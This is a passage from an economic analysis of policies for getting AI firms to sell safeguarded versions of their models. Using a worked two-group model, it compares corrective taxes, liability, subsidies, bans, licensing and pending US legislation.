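Suppose the unit cost of safety is $20 and the harm per use is $30. The firm then sells only the unrestricted version, and welfare is $78 per user. It would be $86 if the firm also sold the safe version. The table shows the effects of various policies in this case, in the two-group model with a single firm. Tax revenue counts as neither a gain nor a loss to society, because the government can return it.

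| Policy | What the firm sells | Firm's profit per user | Government revenue per user | Welfare per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unrestricted only | $100 | $0 | $78 |
| $11 tax on each unrestricted subscription | both | $89.80 | $2.20 | $86 |
| $30 tax on each unrestricted subscription | both | $86 | $6 | $86 |
| $11 subsidy for each safe subscription | both | $100.80 | −$8.80 | $86 |
| Ban on the unrestricted version | safe only | $80 | $0 | $80 |
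| Order to offer a safe version at any price | unrestricted only, in practice | $100 | $0 | $78 |
| Research that cuts *c* to $9 | both | $100.80 | minus the cost of the research | $94.80 before that cost |

### A tax on the unrestricted version

If the government charges the firm *t* for each unrestricted subscription, the firm saves *t* whenever it moves an ordinary user to the safe version. The private threshold becomes

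$$c_{\text{private}} = \min\left(v,\ \frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda} + t\right).$$

A $10 tax raises the threshold from $10 to $20, which leaves this firm indifferent, and a slightly higher tax makes it keep the safe version. Averaged over all users, an $11 tax costs the firm $10.20 compared with no policy, costs capability-seeking users $8 because they pay $140 again, raises $2.20 for the government, and benefits third parties by $24. The government doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm, because any tax between $10 and $60 has the same effect on what the firm sells. Above $60, the firm stops selling the unrestricted version.

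The tax must fall on what causes the harm. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott considers a factory whose smoke hurts a nearby business, and argues that taxing the factory's product is generally a mistake when the smoke does the damage. A $30 tax on every AGI subscription, safe or not, would leave the firm earning $62 from selling both versions and $70 from selling only the unrestricted one, so it would still drop the safe version. A tax on computing could make matters worse by raising *c*, the extra cost of the safe version. If the unrestricted version uses $20 of computing and the safe one uses $40, a 10% tax raises *c* from $20 to $22.

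The required tax is much smaller on the rough figures for Anthropic's safeguards, which cost about $2.70 per ordinary user, mostly in lost value. Anthropic charges no premium for lifting them, so a tax of slightly more than $2.70 on a $100 unrestricted subscription would be enough to keep the safe version on sale, whether there was one seller or several.

### Why the right tax depends on competition

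When two identical firms compete, neither can collect the premium, so only the tax gives them a reason to sell the safe version.

| Tax on each unrestricted subscription | Private threshold with one firm | Private threshold with two identical firms |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $20 | $30 | $20 |
| $30 | $40 | $30 |

The social threshold is $30 throughout. A tax equal to the harm is therefore exactly right for competing firms and too high for a single firm. If *c* were $35, a single firm paying that tax would spend $35 on each ordinary user to prevent $30 of damage, and welfare would be $74 per user instead of $78.

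Even with the tax, the single firm is too willing to sell both versions because it counts the premium it charges capability-seeking users as a gain. When *c* is $20 and it sells both versions, its after-tax profit and welfare are each $86. When it sells only the unrestricted version, its profit is $70 but welfare is $78, because each capability-seeking user keeps $40 of value.

In 1969, the economist James Buchanan gave the classic warning about taxing a monopolist. A monopolist already sells less than is best for society in order to keep its price high, and a tax can make it sell even less. Suppose four readers would pay $30 for a book and six would pay $20, printing is free, and each copy does $15 of damage to a river. The publisher charges $20 and sells all ten copies, each worth more to its reader than the damage it does. With a $15 tax on each copy, the publisher would earn $50 selling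 ten copies at $20 but $60 selling four at $30, so it raises the price and six worthwhile sales are lost. Competing publishers facing the same tax would charge $15 and sell all ten.

The AGI firm similarly protects its premium by keeping the unrestricted version from ordinary users, which affects them as a $10 tax would. The right tax on a single firm is therefore $20. But Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, find that taxing a monopolist can still help if its market power distorts the outcome only slightly. In the two-group model, a $30 tax leads to mistakes only when *c* is between $30 and $40, at a cost of at most $8 per user. Without a tax, the firm makes mistakes when *c* is between $10 and $30, at a cost of up to $16 per user.

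If the tax were reduced to $20 and competitors then arrived, the threshold would fall to $20, which is too low. A tax $10 below the harm can also leave capability-seeking users with unrestricted AGI when it would be best for society if everyone had the safe version. This would be the case if *h* were $65 and *c* $20. With a $55 tax, the firm would earn $81 per user from selling both versions and $80 from selling only the safe one, so it would continue to sell both.

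The best tax also depends on the market power of the companies that supply safeguards. *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* finds that the best pollution tax differs from the harm depending on the relative market power of polluters and the firms that sell them clean-up equipment. Suppose an AI firm buys its filters from a supplier that charges $35 for something that costs $20 to provide. Competing AI firms would then keep using the filters only if the tax were above $35, which is more than the $30 harm.

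### Liability

A firm that must compensate victims can treat the payments it expects as a tax. If it expects to pay for a third of the $30 harm, the threshold rises to $20, which is just enough for it to sell the safe version. Two competing firms would have to expect to pay for two-thirds. In practice, firms pay for less than the full harm because some victims never learn what hurt them, and others cannot prove it or don't sue.

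Liability has an advantage over a flat tax on unrestricted subscriptions because it also covers the harm that a supposedly safe version still does. In the earlier example, the firm preferred a $2 safeguard that prevented a tenth of the harm to an $8 safeguard that prevented all of it. A flat tax doesn't change that preference if both versions count as safe. But if the firm is liable for a third of the harm, it expects to pay $9 in damages per ordinary user with the $2 safeguard. That safeguard then costs $11 in total, so the firm chooses the $8 one.

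What victims must prove affects how much a firm expects to pay in damages. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has drafted a law for US states to adopt that would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for catastrophic harm without requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect. Developers could not use contracts to make others cover their losses, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The institute expects the law to give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release.

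According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn. An unrestricted AGI that helps a fraudster causes harm, but it may be working exactly as its buyer wished. The outcome of a lawsuit would then depend on whether the court considered the missing limits a design defect.

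### Damage beyond what the firm can pay

Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can pay no more in damages than it earns from sales:

$$\text{payment} = \min(\text{harm},\ \text{revenue}).$$

The developer ignores any damage above its revenue, so it releases systems that society would want it to hold back.

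Suppose the $30 of harm in the two-group model is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the unrestricted version does no damage, and in the remaining case it does $30,000 of damage for each unrestricted user. The firm is liable for all of the damage but has only its revenue to pay with. A disaster would do $30,000 of damage per user if everyone had the unrestricted version and $6,000 per user if the firm sold both, and either amount would bankrupt the firm. It therefore expects to pay about 10 cents per user in both cases, and the threshold stays at about $10. For full liability to keep the safe version on sale at a unit cost of $20, the firm would need about $14,000 in assets per user, or $140 billion with 10 million users.

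An upfront charge equal to the expected harm avoids this problem, because the firm can pay $30 out of each $140 subscription. Compulsory insurance could work similarly if the insurer based its premium on the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

When a developer first tests its system on a limited number of people, an upfront charge may not be enough to stop it from testing on too many. The charge cannot exceed what the developer can pay, so once it takes all the revenue from the test, it cannot rise further. The developer still makes the right decision later about full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) had concluded that upfront charges work fully despite limited liability, but in their model even a tiny test revealed as much as a large one.

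Full liability is too weak when a firm expects less harm than society does. A firm that expects $6 of harm where society expects $30 will treat full liability as a $6 tax, which raises its threshold only to $16. An upfront charge based on the government's own estimate would solve this in the two-group model, but not fully in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, where the developer may itself suffer from the harm and gains from learning about it. The right charge then depends on what the developer believes, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

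Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The limit on the first stage matters because an optimistic developer would test on far more people than is best for society. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that expects twice the benefit relative to the cost will test on up to four times as many people.

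Their model has only one product, which the regulator approves or withdraws. With two versions, a regulator could approve the safe one for everybody and keep the other in testing. Still, the argument for requiring approval is strongest where liability fails because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets and nobody can estimate it well.

### Subsidies and cheaper safety

The subsidy for each safe subscription must exceed the difference between *c* and the private threshold, which is $10 here. With 10 million users, 8 million of them ordinary, the subsidy costs just over $80 million in total. Competing firms would need more than $20 per subscription, which would cost twice as much.

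A subsidy and a tax of the same size have the same effect on the firm's choice, but the subsidy raises its profit and the tax lowers it. Winning the race to AGI is worth $100.80 per user with an $11 subsidy and $89.80 with an $11 tax, so the subsidy gives developers more reason to hurry. If *c* turned out to be below $10, the government would also be paying for safe subscriptions that the firm would have sold anyway. It would also have to check that the versions it paid for were safe.

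Research that reduces the unit cost of safety can change the firm's choice without any rule. If *c* falls from $20 to $9, the firm sells both versions because that earns it 80 cents more per user, and welfare rises by $16.80 per user. With 10 million users, the research is worth $168 million to society but only $8 million to the firm, so governments or donors have a good reason to pay for it.

Research that lowers *c* helps a government that subsidises safety, even if *c* stays above $10. Cutting *c* from $20 to $12, for example, reduces the minimum subsidy from $10 to $2 and the total bill from $80 million to $16 million. It also reduces the tax needed to make competing firms sell the safe version. Both effects support Gans's modest hope for socially minded efforts.

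### Bans and orders

If the government bans the unrestricted version, the firm sells the safe one to everyone, and welfare is $80 per user. That is slightly better than the $78 without a policy, but worse than the $86 with both versions, because capability-seeking users lose something worth more to them than the harm it does. The ban is worse than no policy if *h* is below $28. At $25, for example, welfare is $80 with the ban and $83 without a policy.

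A ban is the best policy when *h* is above $60, or when a single unrestricted user could cause a large enough catastrophe.

A ban can also have exceptions. Suppose the government lets the firm sell the unrestricted version only to licensed users, all the capability-seeking users get a licence, and checks reduce the harm each of them causes from $30 to $10. Welfare is then $90 per user before the cost of the checks. The firm also keeps the safe version at any *c* up to $100, because it has nothing else to sell to ordinary users, and this is wasteful if *c* is above $30. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access in roughly this way, and a licensing law would stop them from abandoning the practice when it became unprofitable.

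A rule that only required the firm to offer a safe version would do nothing, because the firm could price it at $1,000, sell none, and keep selling the unrestricted version at $100. Requiring the safe version to cost at least $1 less than the unrestricted one would work better. If the firm kept the unrestricted version at $100, ordinary users would buy the safe one at $99, and the firm would earn $83.20 per user. It would instead charge $100 for the safe version and $140 for the unrestricted one, because it would then earn $92 per user.

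But the firm could evade this rule by making the safe version slow or irritating. If ordinary users valued it at $97, they would rather pay $100 for the unrestricted one. The rule therefore needs to set a standard for quality as well as price, and regulators would have to distinguish necessary safeguards from deliberate inconvenience.

### Rules for developers and for the businesses they supply

Many people use AI through a business, such as a hospital or a bank, that adapts a developer's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak safety standard for these businesses can make the final product less safe. They assume that the developer invests first, the business builds on the developer's work, and the two share the revenue.

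A simplified version with safety alone shows how this happens. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $20, which the developer and the business split equally, and adding *x* units costs whoever adds them *x*² dollars. Each adds five units, because a sixth would cost $11 and bring in only $10. The product ends up with ten units, and each party earns $75. Now suppose a law requires the business to bring the finished product to at least nine units. The developer stops investing in safety, because the business has to reach nine anyway. The developer now earns $90, the business earns $9, and safety falls from ten units to nine.

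Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen throughout a broad class of cases, but only when the standard is at or below the level of safety the market would have reached without it. It doesn't happen when the standard applies only to the developer. Suitable standards for both can even make both better off. In the simplified version, if the developer must provide at least eight units and the finished product must have sixteen, each earns $96, because neither can leave the work to the other.

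Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference partly to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The business's response to the developer also differs. In the simplified example, the business adds five units whatever the developer does, so the developer's work raises the total. In Tsoy's model, a business adds enough to the developer's work to reach its own target. A standard below that target changes nothing, and a higher one makes businesses do more without making the developer do less.

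Tsoy also compares ways of regulating this market. When audits require more safety from the developer, the businesses do less, but total safety never falls. Fines make accidents more expensive for the businesses, so preventing accidents is worth more to them. A subsidy makes safety data cheaper, and it should go to the businesses if they do some of the safety work themselves, or to the developer if they do none.

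When the businesses do some of that work and doubling the data halves the remaining accident costs, either doubling the cost of accidents or halving the cost of safety data raises their target for safety data by about 41%. The fine reduces profits, while the subsidy needs public money, which the government could partly recover by taxing the companies. Overly strict audits and fines can make businesses stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes, so these results apply more to unreliable chatbots than to biological weapons.

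### Proposals and powers in the United States

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third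 parties.

That liability would cover accidents better than misuse, since a model that helps a fraudster is doing what its user intended. If $12 of the $30 of harm came from unintended actions and the firm expected to pay for all of it, the threshold would rise to $22, and the firm would sell the safe version at a unit cost of $20. If only $6 came from unintended actions, the threshold would be $16 and the firm would drop the safe version. The power to block a release could cover the remaining harm. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and open-weight models could match today's closed ones well before then at the pace the UK's AI Security Institute measured in cybersecurity.

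Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Its effect in the two-group model depends on what the regulator approves. Approving only the safe version effectively bans the unrestricted one, and welfare is $80. Approving the unrestricted version for licensed users could raise welfare to $86 or more. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies more on the power to block a model.

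Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so this was in effect a temporary ban on both versions. In the two-group model, withdrawing the safe version costs society $80 for each ordinary user, and makes sense only if that version does more than $80 of harm per ordinary user. The real loss was smaller because customers still had Anthropic's older models.

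A White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Audits could help firms charge for safeguards that customers cannot see.

### Sellers outside the government's reach

Gans concludes that lasting safety points to a global "government-run endeavour". Public ownership alone would not be enough, because a public developer competing with a private firm would lose $8 per user, like the socially minded rival considered earlier. Subsidising a private firm would cost at least as much.

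A government that also barred private sellers could price each version at its full cost, including the harm, which would bring welfare to $86. A private monopolist paying a suitable tax would achieve the same welfare. Public ownership has a clearer advantage when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when inspectors can't tell whether a private firm is running its safeguards.

Foreign competition can undermine taxes, bans and public developers, a problem that Gans's call for a global effort addresses. If a foreign firm can sell the unrestricted version to the same customers for almost nothing, an ordinary user has no reason to pay $20 for the safe one at home. A $30 tax on domestic sellers would then raise no revenue and prevent no harm. Subsidies would still work, but they would have to cover the whole $20. Cheaper safeguards would reduce the subsidy needed.
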